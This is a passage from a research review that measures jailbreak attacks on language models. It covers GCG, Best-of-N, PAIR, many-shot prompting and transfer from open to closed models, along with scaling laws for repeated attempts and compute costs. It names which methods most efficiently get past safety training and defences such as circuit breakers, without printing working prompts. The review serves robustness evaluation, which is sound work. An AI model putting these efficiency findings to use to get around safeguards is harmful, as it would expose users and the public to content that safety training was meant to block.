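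The experiment used a tiny three-layer network with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, trained on children's stories. GCG searched for a nonsense opening that would lead to a given continuation. It succeeded 95.9% of the time on the ordinary model and 82.8% on the variant that was best at recovering its inputs. The average number of steps hardly changed, from 277 to 284, so step count alone would not reveal the training's effect.

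Another variant cut GCG's success to 0.8%. Gabrielli and colleagues retrained it from scratch, got the same result, and say it needs further investigation. The result calls for caution because this method trains the gradients that GCG uses to shortlist its swaps, and their search stopped after ten consecutive steps without improvement. If training had made the gradients uninformative, the search would stop early and miss many working inputs. A search that tries swaps at random, or one that uses gradients from the ordinary model, could show whether the outputs are unreachable or the search was too weak. The experiment also involved no safety training, so it can't show whether undesired outputs would become harder to reach.

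### Robust training in 2026

The most persuasive recent result comes from a test in which the attacker learned from the defended model. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, used pairs of prompts, each a plain harmful request and a disguised version that had got past the model. They trained the model so that its activations on the disguised version matched the original model's activations on the plain one. They compared activations only at the last few tokens before the reply, usually about six, which are the same for both prompts. About a hundred pairs were enough to train each model.

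The attacker was another language model, trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts that worked on one particular target. It succeeded almost every time on all five undefended reasoning models. After activation training, its success rate on harmful requests dropped to nearly zero on three of the five. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by a few points.

The same training worked less well against prompt injection. On Gemma-4-E4B, neither activation training nor the alternative, training on the model's outputs, stopped the learning attacker. On GPT-OSS-20B, which method worked better depended on the attack. One set of fixed injections succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. The learning attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time after output training and 37.0% after activation training. Testing only the fixed injections would therefore have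 favoured output training, even though it was the weaker defence against the learning attacker.

The attacker in this study wrote ordinary text and did not use gradients, so we can infer little from a rate near zero about the strange strings that white-box search tends to find. There is also direct evidence that the trained models can still produce the refused replies. Shah and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that controls refusal, and subtracting it made a defended model comply again.

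Some of GCG's lowest success rates are harder to interpret. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) compares training methods that expose a model to disturbed activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, one established method reduced GCG's success rate to 2%, and another that needs much less computation reduced it to 15%. On Qwen-2.5-3B, however, random token changes still succeeded 38% of the time against the second method, more often than GCG did, so a tester who relied on GCG would have overestimated the protection. The paper suggests that random changes look less like the disturbances used in training.

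*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection that labels every token with its source, so that the model can ignore instructions from untrusted text. After 2,000 steps, GCG succeeded 1.44% of the time, compared with 50.71% without the defence. The researchers attribute the drop to the search having no gradient to follow, because no wording can change a token's label. They are right that an attacker can't change the labels, but some text might still influence the model despite its label, and a search without a useful gradient would be unlikely to find it.

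### Why a step count isn't a property of the model

The number of steps a search needs depends on the algorithm as well as the model. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents found search algorithms that succeeded up to 80% of the time on one safeguard model, which screens messages for other models. Earlier algorithms had succeeded at most 50% of the time on the same model with the same compute budget, so the improvement came entirely from the algorithms.

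A search's starting point also affects whether it succeeds and how quickly. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) compared different starting texts for the same requests to Llama-2. Texts with a lower loss before the search began usually led to success in fewer steps, with a median rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match between the two orders). Better starting texts also raised the success rate and reduced the computation needed. Yang and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale when they started searches from earlier checkpoints.

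An algorithm that takes more steps can still use far less computation. From a single starting point, 5,000 steps of the optimiser by Hu, Yu and colleagues require about 15,000 runs of the model, roughly one-seventeenth of the computation needed for GCG's standard 500 steps.

The computation measured for a successful search is an upper limit on the computation needed to reach that output, because the best possible search may need far less. The rise in GCG's computation across the training stages of Tulu 3 therefore describes how GCG performs on Tulu 3. A different algorithm might need no more computation for the later versions than for the base model, or might rank the versions differently.

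### What a sound measurement needs

A tester should use several algorithms, including at least one that doesn't rely on gradients, and count a request as reachable if any of them succeeds. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Every attack did poorly on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. For Zephyr R2D2, a tester using only two white-box methods would count 0% of requests as reachable, while adding one black-box method would raise that to at least 76.5%.

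Researchers also need to run each algorithm from several random starts. If ten starts for the same target end with very different losses, the search is getting stuck, and its failures are weak evidence that the target is unreachable. If all ten end at nearly the same high loss, the target may be unreachable, although they could all be failing for the same reason. The judge's verdicts also need to be checked against human labels. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and finds that their ranking changes with how researchers measure success.

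Results should be reported as a curve of success rate against computation, because the success rate at one amount of computation doesn't show how success changes with longer searches. In the experiment by Gabrielli and colleagues, the curves for two training variants crossed, so one variant looked more robust in short searches and the other in long ones. The computation should include any work done beforehand, such as searching earlier checkpoints or preparing good starting texts. Otherwise a search can appear to need little computation when most of it was done earlier.

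If the curve levels off below 100%, the remaining outputs may be unreachable or the search may be too weak, so the tester also needs cases with known solutions. Harmless cases are easy to make. For example, *Claudini* uses sequences of ten random tokens as targets and allows a 15-token prompt, which leaves room for an instruction to repeat the target. Cases on safety-trained models are more informative, and a slow search that uses a lot of compute can supply them for testing one that uses less. The prompt-injection experiment by Yang and colleagues is in effect such a test, because GCG from scratch failed on examples that their checkpoint search solved.

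## How many repeated attempts do black-box attacks need, and how does alignment change that?

A black-box attacker can keep sending a request, with or without changes, until the model gives the undesired reply. If safety training makes that reply a thousand times less likely, the attacker needs about a thousand times as many attempts. This effect is much larger for some requests than for others. In the most direct comparison available, a typical request took an estimated 40 times as many attempts on a chat model as on its base version. The factor was about 2 for the easiest requests and several hundred for the hardest.

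### A fixed chance per attempt

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of attempts K needed for even odds of success is

K = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.69/p

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs about 693 attempts for a 50% chance of success at p = 10⁻³, and 693,000 at p = 10⁻⁶. A 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, or 3,000 and 3 million respectively. In Behavior Expectation Bounds, by contrast, the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the weight of the undesired behavior in the model's distribution. Repetition is therefore an inefficient way to overcome strong alignment, but it requires no skill and no access to the model's weights.

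The calculation assumes that the attempts differ. If a model uses greedy decoding and the attacker resends the same text, a thousand attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks, points out that the variation must come from the prompts or from randomness in the model or its defences. It recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1, so nearly every attempt produced a new reply.

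### Why the average rises more slowly

Researchers usually report the average success rate across a whole test set, which changes differently over repeated attempts than the success rate on a single request. For example, a test set might have four equal groups of requests, with success chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt, for an average of 2.8%. The table compares this set with one in which every request has a 2.8% chance.

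| Attempts per request | Four unequal groups | Every request at 2.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 43.5% | 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.2% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 90.8% | 100% |

In the unequal set, the easy requests succeed early, and the remaining attempts go to requests that rarely succeed. Each tenfold increase in attempts mostly adds successes from one more group of requests.

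Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work out when such a mixture produces a power law, which for attack success has the form

−ln(success rate) = aK^(−b)

When the success rate is high, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. Every tenfold increase in attempts then divides that share by 10^b. Under mild conditions, they prove that this happens for large K exactly when the density of requests with a success chance of p per attempt is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. For example, if chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the remaining share after K attempts is 1/(K + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. A smaller b means more requests have chances close to zero, so the average success rate rises more slowly.

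The explanation was tested against data from repeated attacks on several chat models, using 159 HarmBench requests. For each individual request, −ln(success rate) fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts. Across all requests, −ln(average success rate) fell as a power law on most of the models. On Llama 3 8B it fell faster than any power law, because every request succeeded within the budget and there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

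The power law thus depends partly on which requests are in the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose requests of varied difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to pay attention to neat patterns. For an attacker who wants one particular reply, the exponential curve for that request applies, and the average across requests doesn't show whether the request's chance of success per attempt, p, is 1% or one in a million.

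### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The attack data came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The method makes small random changes to how a request is written, collects one reply to each version, and stops at the first harmful reply. It doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones, which makes it close to pure repetition. A judge model screened the replies, and people reviewed those it flagged.

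With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro, all commercial models from 2024. Sending the unaltered request once succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successes took at most 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

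Power laws fitted most of the curves well. The slope b was similar for many models, but the starting level a varied widely. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success rates of 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000 imply a slope of about 0.28. If the curve continued unchanged, a 95% success rate would take about 3 million attempts. Because the slope is so shallow, doubling a means the attacker needs about twelve times as many attempts to reach the same success rate.

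Hughes and colleagues also used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 10,000. For text requests, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. On GPT-4o, the measured curve bent away from the straight line that a power law would give on logarithmic axes.

The slope also depends on how the attacker varies the request. After 500 attempts, random changes had succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests to three commercial models, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for resending the original text. The changes do not seem to uncover reliable weaknesses, because a text prompt that had worked produced another harmful reply only about 30% of the time when it was sent again.

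Some requests were hard on nearly every model. Rankings of requests by the number of attempts they took typically had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 between models. The exception was a Llama model with circuit breakers, whose correlations with other models were 0.3 to 0.5. The overall attack success rate against it was 52%, compared with 94% for a Llama model without that defence. The extra training therefore appears to have changed which requests were hardest and made the average request harder.

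### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation, and replaces it with a model from the physics of glass. A particle in a glassy material sits in a trap and escapes only through a rare jump over a barrier. In the analogy, the trap is the model's tendency to refuse and every sampled reply is one attempt to jump out. The chance of success for one variation of a request is

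p = e^(−α − η/T)

with a maximum of 1. Here α is the request's baseline barrier, which is the same for every variation. The number η is an extra barrier that differs at random from one variation to the next, and T is the sampling temperature. Across requests, α follows a bell curve. For any one request, η follows an exponential distribution, in which low barriers are common and high ones rare, and its average differs between requests. Five numbers then describe a chat model's resistance: the mean and spread of α, the mean and spread of a parameter that sets the typical size of η, and the correlation between the two barriers.

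The depth of a request's trap combines both barriers. It is E = −ln(p̄), where p̄ is the chance of success averaged over all variations. A depth of 3 corresponds to a 5% chance of success per attempt, and a depth of 4.6 to 1%. Each additional unit of depth multiplies the number of attempts needed by about 2.7.

If an attacker tries N variations and samples M replies to each, the outcome depends on the combination

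z = N × M × e^(−μ)

where μ is the average depth across requests. This is the number of successes the attacker should expect on a request of average depth. The share of requests that never succeed is the average of

exp(−z e^(σξ))

where σ is the spread of the depths and ξ is drawn from a standard bell curve. Doubling the number of attempts has the same effect as making every trap 0.69 units shallower. More variations and more replies per variation are interchangeable only while M is small. After that, further replies to the same variation add less and less, because some variations have barriers too high for repetition to help much.

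The theory predicts that models with the same spread give the same curve when their results are plotted against z, even if one model needs far more attempts than another. Biroli tested five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and their results fell close to the predicted family of curves. The models formed two groups, with spreads of about 0.5 and 1.8. The difference matters most in long attacks. At z = 100, the formula predicts that the attack still fails on about 0.6% of requests when the spread is 1.8, and on practically none when it is 0.5.

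### How much alignment deepened the traps

The five models include a base model and its instruction-tuned version. These are the estimates, with the chance of success per attempt for a request of average depth:

| Model | Average depth | Spread | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6% |
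| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3.03 | 0.69 | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6.4% |

The average depth was 3.68 units higher for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B than for the base version, so an attack needs about 40 times as many attempts. Roughly 1.6 units of the increase came from a higher baseline barrier, and the rest came from random variations being less useful to the attacker.

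The spread grew more than fivefold, so the extra protection was very uneven. The chat version needs only about twice as many attempts as the base version for requests two standard deviations easier than average on each model, but about 700 times as many for requests two standard deviations harder. Alignment therefore shifted the curve and also flattened it. Biroli notes that a wide spread helps a developer against attackers with large budgets but hurts against those with small ones.

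The other rows can't be used to rank the models. In most runs, the variations were random noise added to the prompt's embeddings, which requires white-box access. Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise for each chat model until the median success rate was between 1% and 5%, so similar depths partly result from the set-up. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, weaker noise raised the average depth from 3.4 to 6.8, a 29-fold increase in attempts with no change to the model. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B received the same amount of noise, so comparing them is much fairer, although instruction tuning teaches a model more than refusal.

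The factor of 40 is also specific to this kind of attack. Under JailBroken's fixed rewordings, the base and final versions of Tulu 3 differed by a factor of only about three. Rewordings chosen for their effect may get around a barrier that random noise can overcome only by chance.

The depths also depend on the judge. The main judge marked 4.4% of replies as unsafe, about 15 times the 0.3% that HarmBench's classifier marked on the same replies. People who checked a sample from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct agreed with 14% of the main judge's unsafe verdicts and 79% of the classifier's. The table uses the main judge, so it probably understates how many attempts it takes to get a truly harmful reply.

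### The 10,000-attempt test

A model with five adjustable parameters can fit many curves, so a better test is whether it predicts attacks much longer than those used to fit it. Biroli fitted the model to 100 variations of each of 400 AdvBench requests, with 300 replies per variation. A separate attack then sent 10,000 new variations of each request to the two instruction-tuned Qwen models and sampled one reply per variation.

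Beyond the range of the fit, the trap model's predicted share of unbroken requests was typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the measured share for both Qwen models. Feng and colleagues' rival model, which assumes a fixed power law, was off by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 for the larger one. The trap model was also more accurate when HarmBench's classifier judged the replies, or when both judges had to agree. When fitted to a random half of the requests under these stricter rules, it predicted the results for the other half to within a factor of 1.2.

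The slope of the measured curve rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. The trap model predicts this increase because very deep traps are rarer under a bell curve than a power law requires. Over many attempts, the average success rate therefore rises faster than a power law fitted to the early attempts would suggest. The forecasts by Hughes and colleagues erred in the same direction.

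The test covered only two small language models from one family, and the 10,000 variations used embedding noise. The statistical model also fitted a shorter run well, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, when the text itself was changed at random, as in Best-of-N. It doesn't apply to methods such as GCG and PAIR, which use each failure to improve the next attempt.

Biroli also tested the effect of sampling temperature. In the model, temperature affects only the random barrier η, not α. Using data from a temperature of 1, the model predicted results at four other temperatures with about a quarter or less of the error of a version in which temperature affects both barriers.

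### Does success eventually grow exponentially?

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that attack success grows slowly, as a power law, when an attacker only repeats attempts, but exponentially when the attacker also injects an adversarial prompt. If repetition alone eventually led to exponential growth, a developer who extrapolated from short attacks would badly underestimate the risk from long ones.

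Biroli argues that the exponential phase can come from having too few test requests. In the four-group example above, only the 0.01% group is left after 10,000 attempts, so the average follows that group's exponential curve from then on. Similarly, a real test set has a single hardest request, which accounts for most of the remaining failures once the number of attempts is well past 1/p for that request. The average can therefore become exponential without any change in the chat model.

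The data support this account. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, every request succeeded at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts according to the main judge, so the hardest had about a 1% chance per attempt, and the curve should start to leave the predicted path after roughly 100 attempts. The curve did leave that path and became exponential at large budgets. When Biroli drew smaller random sets from the 400 requests, the break came earlier, and adding requests moved it later. Under HarmBench's stricter classifier, the predicted break is at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the experiment.

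Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same explanation for Llama 3 8B, based on different data. It doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli did not rerun their attacks, but it might explain why they saw exponential growth only with injected prompts. An injected prompt that makes every request easier would let the hardest one succeed after fewer attempts, which would move the break into the range they measured. Repeating their experiment with several times as many requests would show whether the break moves.

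### LIAR and the Safety-Net score

All of these curves describe attacks that have already been run. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) look for a guarantee about how an attack improves with more attempts, and for a way to estimate a model's resistance without running a full attack. Their method, LIAR, uses a small language model (GPT-2) to write N random additions to a request and keeps the one that works best.

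They treat the attack as ordinary alignment with the goal reversed. The attacker's reward is higher when the target model gives the undesired reply a higher probability. Let ρ₀ be the distribution of additions that GPT-2 writes and ρ* the distribution that the best possible attacker would use. They then prove a bound on the gap in reward between LIAR and that attacker:

gap ≤ KL(ρ*, ρ₀) / (N − 1)

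Doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the bound. The divergence in the numerator is large when GPT-2 would rarely write the best additions.

The bound concerns reward and doesn't predict the success rate. Suppose only one addition in a million works. The divergence is then ln(10⁶), or 13.8, and 1,000 attempts lower the bound to about 0.014, but the chance that any of those attempts works is only 0.1%.

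Success rates rose much more slowly than a fixed chance per attempt would imply. Averaged over six target models, LIAR succeeded on 33% of AdvBench requests with one attempt, 60% with ten and 79% with a hundred. If every request had a 33% chance on each attempt, ten attempts would have succeeded on 98% of them. The three averages fit a power law with a slope of about 0.34, close to the slope for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Best-of-N experiments. LIAR's rates are probably too high, because Beetham and colleagues scored replies by matching keywords in the first 30 or so tokens.

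Their second contribution, the Safety-Net, compares two imaginary models. One has been trained only to be unsafe, while the other starts as the safety-trained model and then receives further training towards the attacker's goal. The Safety-Net is the difference between their average unsafe rewards. If it is small, the safety-trained model offers little resistance, since further training makes it almost as unsafe as the other. The researchers prove that it can't exceed

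max(R_unsafe − R_safe) − min(R_unsafe − R_safe)

where R_unsafe and R_safe are the rewards for unsafe and safe behaviour, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all replies. This is a ceiling, so a high value allows strong resistance but doesn't guarantee it.

Nobody can measure the ideal rewards, so the researchers use a rough substitute. They write ten additions to each request and measure how unexpected an agreeable first word is under the model after each one. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest of these values. Models with higher scores tended to resist three other attacks better. Llama-2-7B had a high score and was hard to attack, while Falcon-7B had a low score and was easy to attack. Pythia-7B was an exception, with a fairly high score despite being among the more vulnerable models.

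The Pythia result shows a weakness in the substitute score. A wide range means that the additions strongly affect the model's first word, which could also be true of a model with no safety training. The score takes little computation and may help a developer compare versions of one model during training, but unlike trap depth, it can't be converted into a number of attempts.

### Repetition inside a single prompt

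An attacker can also put the repetition into one long prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil, Durmus and colleagues introduced in 2024, the prompt contains many example exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The measure of effort is the number of examples, n, instead of the number of attempts.

Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-probability of the undesired reply fell roughly as a power law, Cn^(−s), where n is the number of examples in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the starting level C but did not reduce the slope s, so attackers needed more examples, but longer prompts still worked. If s were 0.5, for instance, training that doubled C would mean an attacker needed four times as many examples to reach the same probability. In the trap model, alignment also made the curve flatter, but that curve shows how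 many requests succeed after many separate tries, whereas Anil and colleagues measured the probability of a reply as its prompt grows.

Putting many examples in a prompt and making many attempts reinforce each other. Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt with 100 examples succeeded by itself on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding it to Best-of-N reduced the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. In the trap model, this is equivalent to making every trap about three units shallower.

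In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) tested reinforcement learning against attacks like these, using a harmless undesired output. They asked models to add small numbers after reading a misleading argument. Another language model wrote arguments for a chosen wrong answer, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and kept those that made the target model give it. This is weak inversion by black-box repetition, with an output that anyone can check. Before any special training, forcing one particular wrong answer was almost as easy as causing any mistake.

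The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering correctly despite such arguments. After this training, the search was much less successful, and so were most of the handwritten attacks they had left out of the training. One of those attacks, a philosophical argument, worked as well as before. Changing the last few characters of the question could restore an attack that had stopped working or disable one that still worked. Varying the number of training examples from 500 to 30,000 made little difference to how well the model resisted new arguments.

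One test repeated a false equation many times before the question and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. With the original model, the wrong answer became the more likely one almost immediately. With the hardened model, the right answer stayed more likely until the prompt contained thousands of copies of the equation. Training greatly increased the repetition required, but enough of it still made the wrong answer more likely.

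After about 1,000 steps, the training that hardened the model had also made it much worse at copying short sequences and lowered its scores on some unrelated tests. Freeman and colleagues could not make any model fully robust, and they did not test white-box searches, which might have found inputs that the training never covered.

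## How do white-box and black-box attacks compare on the same models?

An attacker who has a model's weights can also use black-box methods, so the best white-box attack on any given model must succeed at least as often as the best black-box attack with the same budget. But GCG is only one of the methods open to a white-box attacker, and it often obtains fewer harmful replies than black-box methods that write ordinary sentences when researchers run both on the same model.

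### Results on the same models

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tried 27 attacks on four open models, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. They class GCG as white-box and the other 26 as black-box. These are the success rates in percent for GCG and four of the others:

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
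|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| PAIR | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| LAA | 77.1 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 5.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 84.6 | 85.4 | 79.6 | 62.9 |
| Mousetrap | 7.9 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 93.8 |

On Qwen3-8B, 18 of the 26 black-box methods succeeded more often than GCG. One of them, LAA, adapts its prompt to the model in up to 50 rounds. The paper doesn't specify whether this version of LAA reads the model's token probabilities. If it does, it has more access than a user who sees only text, though still much less than GCG. PAIR needs only the text of the replies, and it succeeded three to nine times as often as GCG on each of the four models.

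The best black-box method also changed from model to model. LAA worked on more than three-quarters of requests to the Qwen models and almost never on GPT-OSS-20B, while Mousetrap did the reverse. GCG's success rates were low partly because it ran for only 100 steps with 128 candidates each, about a twentieth of its usual total number of candidates.

Li, Teng and colleagues also gave the models extra training that brought their internal representations of moral concepts closer to human judgements. On Qwen3-8B, this cut GCG's success rate by 60%, from 8.3% to 3.3%. It cut PAIR's rate by only 17% and LAA's by 11%, while ReNeLLM's rose to 90.4%. The exact size of GCG's drop is uncertain because it reflects a fall from 20 successful requests to 8, but a developer who tested only with GCG would have overestimated the benefit. Training the model to state the same moral judgements in its replies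 instead raised GCG's rate to 13.3% and PAIR's to 35.8%.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found a similar order. After ten steps, PAIR matched or beat GCG on all nine model versions they tested with both attacks. Where both attacks reached a 50% success rate, GCG used 1.3 to 10 times as much computation as PAIR to get there. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four families of attack and also finds prompt-based techniques more efficient than optimisation.

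GCG does better when every method may collect the same number of replies. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, allowed 512 replies per request. They ran GCG for 500 steps and scored replies to the prompts from the end of the search. PAIR wrote 512 separate prompts without refining any of them. They also trained a language model of their own to write attacks, using only the target's replies and a judge's scores. These are the percentages of 60 requests on which each method succeeded:

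| Target | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85 | 83 | 50 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 68 | 45 | 88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53 | 33 | 73 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0 | 5 | 5 | 62 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 10 | 5 | 0 | 55 |

GCG matched PAIR on the Qwen models and beat it on Llama 3, so part of PAIR's lead in other studies probably comes from unequal budgets. On the two defended models, GCG found almost no successful attacks, while the trained attacker succeeded on more than half of the requests. The trained attacker had an advantage because the 512 replies don't include those it learned from, but it did about as well on 40 requests left out of its training.

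These rates depend heavily on the threshold for success. In the table, a reply counts as a success only if the judge's harm score exceeds 0.8 out of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, Best-of-N's rate on the model with circuit breakers rises from 5% to 55%. Even the stricter threshold can overcount successes. In one test of a simpler attack on that model, the judge counted success on 36.7% of requests, while a human reader confirmed only 11.7%.

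### Why gradient search falls behind

GCG usually aims for a fixed opening phrase that some models would hardly ever use. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters on Llama 3.1 8B, collecting 50 replies per request. With no search, at least one reply was harmful for 46% of requests. Five steps of GCG aimed at a fixed opening left that figure at 46%, while five steps with an objective that names no particular words raised it to 64%. After 250 steps, the figures were 79% with the fixed opening and 84% with the other objective. The fixed phrase therefore hurts short searches most, and many comparisons use short searches.

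GCG's prompts are also mostly gibberish, which some models seem to resist. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, jailbroke OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1 in fewer rounds than an attack that changes only a string at the end. The paper attributes this to stronger models resisting incoherent text. But PAIR sends many prompts in parallel in each round, so counting rounds understates how many prompts it uses. Gibberish can also help the attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that safety training on attacks in ordinary language made one Qwen model more vulnerable to GCG.

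Every candidate in a language-based attack is a request that the model can understand, and a refusal may help the attacker decide what to change next. To get a forbidden lemonade recipe, for example, the attack might ask what a café needs to serve lemonade. GCG instead chooses among hundreds of thousands of single-token swaps, most of which turn one meaningless string into another.

Language-based attacks depend on the skill of whoever writes the prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Gradient search doesn't need a capable attacking model, so it could become more competitive with language-based attacks when the target is more capable than every available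 attacker.

Beyer and colleagues compared the prompts from each stage of five attacks and found that only the gradient-based GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as the search went on. The other attacks owed much of their success to collecting a new reply at every step. GCG's later prompts made the model less likely to refuse, but the share of seriously harmful replies among those that weren't refusals hardly changed.

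### Counting the cost of prompts and replies

An attack takes effort both to find a prompt and to sample replies to it. Nearly all of GCG's effort goes into finding the prompt, while nearly all of Best-of-N's goes into sampling replies. *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025), a software toolbox for testing models, records the two separately, each in queries, elapsed time and FLOPs, because a single total would not show which step takes the most effort.

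Steps are a poor substitute for these measures. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that deducts points for each step an attack uses. The penalty lowers GCG's scores by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points and PAIR's by more, and the paper suggests that a PAIR step probably uses more resources. Beyer and colleagues found the opposite when they measured FLOPs. One GCG step took as much computation as 92 replies of 256 tokens, and one PAIR step took as much as 35. GCG also uses its whole budget even if it finds a working prompt early, and the prompt with the lowest loss at the end may still fail.

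The comparison by Limbach and colleagues depends heavily on what is counted. To reach an expected success rate of 30%, GCG needed 56 replies per request and PAIR needed 416. The paper lists GCG as using the least computation, under 100 trillion FLOPs, but this figure leaves out the search that found GCG's prompts.

The missing part can be estimated from the measurements by Beyer and colleagues. For a target with 7.6 billion parameters, a 256-token reply takes about 2 × 7.6 billion × 256 FLOPs, or 3.9 trillion. PAIR's prompts came from a model with 8 billion parameters, which read and wrote about 184 tokens for each prompt, or 2.9 trillion FLOPs. In trillions of FLOPs per request, the costs are then:

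| | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Finding prompts | 500 × 92 × 3.9 ≈ 179,000 | 416 × 2.9 ≈ 1,200 |
| Sampling replies | 56 × 3.9 ≈ 220 | 416 × 3.9 ≈ 1,600 |
| Total | about 179,000 | about 2,800 |

GCG used about a seventh as many replies as PAIR but more than 60 times as much computation. This estimate combines two studies and leaves out the judge, so only the rough size of the gap is reliable. The published figure for PAIR's prompts is 75 times the one in the table and appears to include a factor of 75 steps from a different attack, since PAIR wrote each prompt in one pass. Even with that factor, GCG would need about twice as much computation as PAIR.

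Much of GCG's computation would be better used to generate more replies. On Llama 3.1 8B, 250 steps of GCG took as much computation as generating 23,000 replies. A single reply to the resulting prompt was harmful for 37% of requests, while Beyer and colleagues got a harmful reply for 46% by generating 50 replies to the plain request. Some of the difference may be judging error. By shifting computation from search to replies, they matched the original attacks' results with as little as a hundredth of the FLOPs.

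The number of replies sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. After 250 steps of GCG, sampling one reply per request produced a harmful reply for 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% to Llama 3.1 8B. Sampling 50 replies, which gives rare harmful ones more chances to appear, raised the rates to 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

### Carrying prompts from open to closed models

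An attacker without access to a model's weights can search for a prompt on an open model and then send it to the closed one. The search runs on the attacker's machine, where the company that runs the closed model can't see it.

Some token sequences found by a search cannot be produced by typing text. Suppose a vocabulary contains "lemon", "ade" and "lemonade" as three tokens, and a search finds "lemon" followed directly by "ade". Typing those letters produces the single token "lemonade", so the model never receives the sequence that the search found. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation for such merges, whereas earlier tools checked only the added text. In 3,000 runs of GCG, the new check rejected about 2% more of the candidates and affected 94% of the runs. Together with other corrections to token handling, it raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. An output counts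 as reachable by text only if its prompt passes such a check.

Prompts that still work when typed in often fail on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested strings that GCG had found on one open model against Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The strings succeeded on 15% of requests. The paper names two different models as the source of the strings, so it is unclear how similar the source and target were. Limbach and colleagues tested AmpleGCG, a model trained to write strings like the ones GCG finds. With 512 tries per request, it succeeded on 23% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, 2% to Llama 3 8B and none to the version with circuit breakers.

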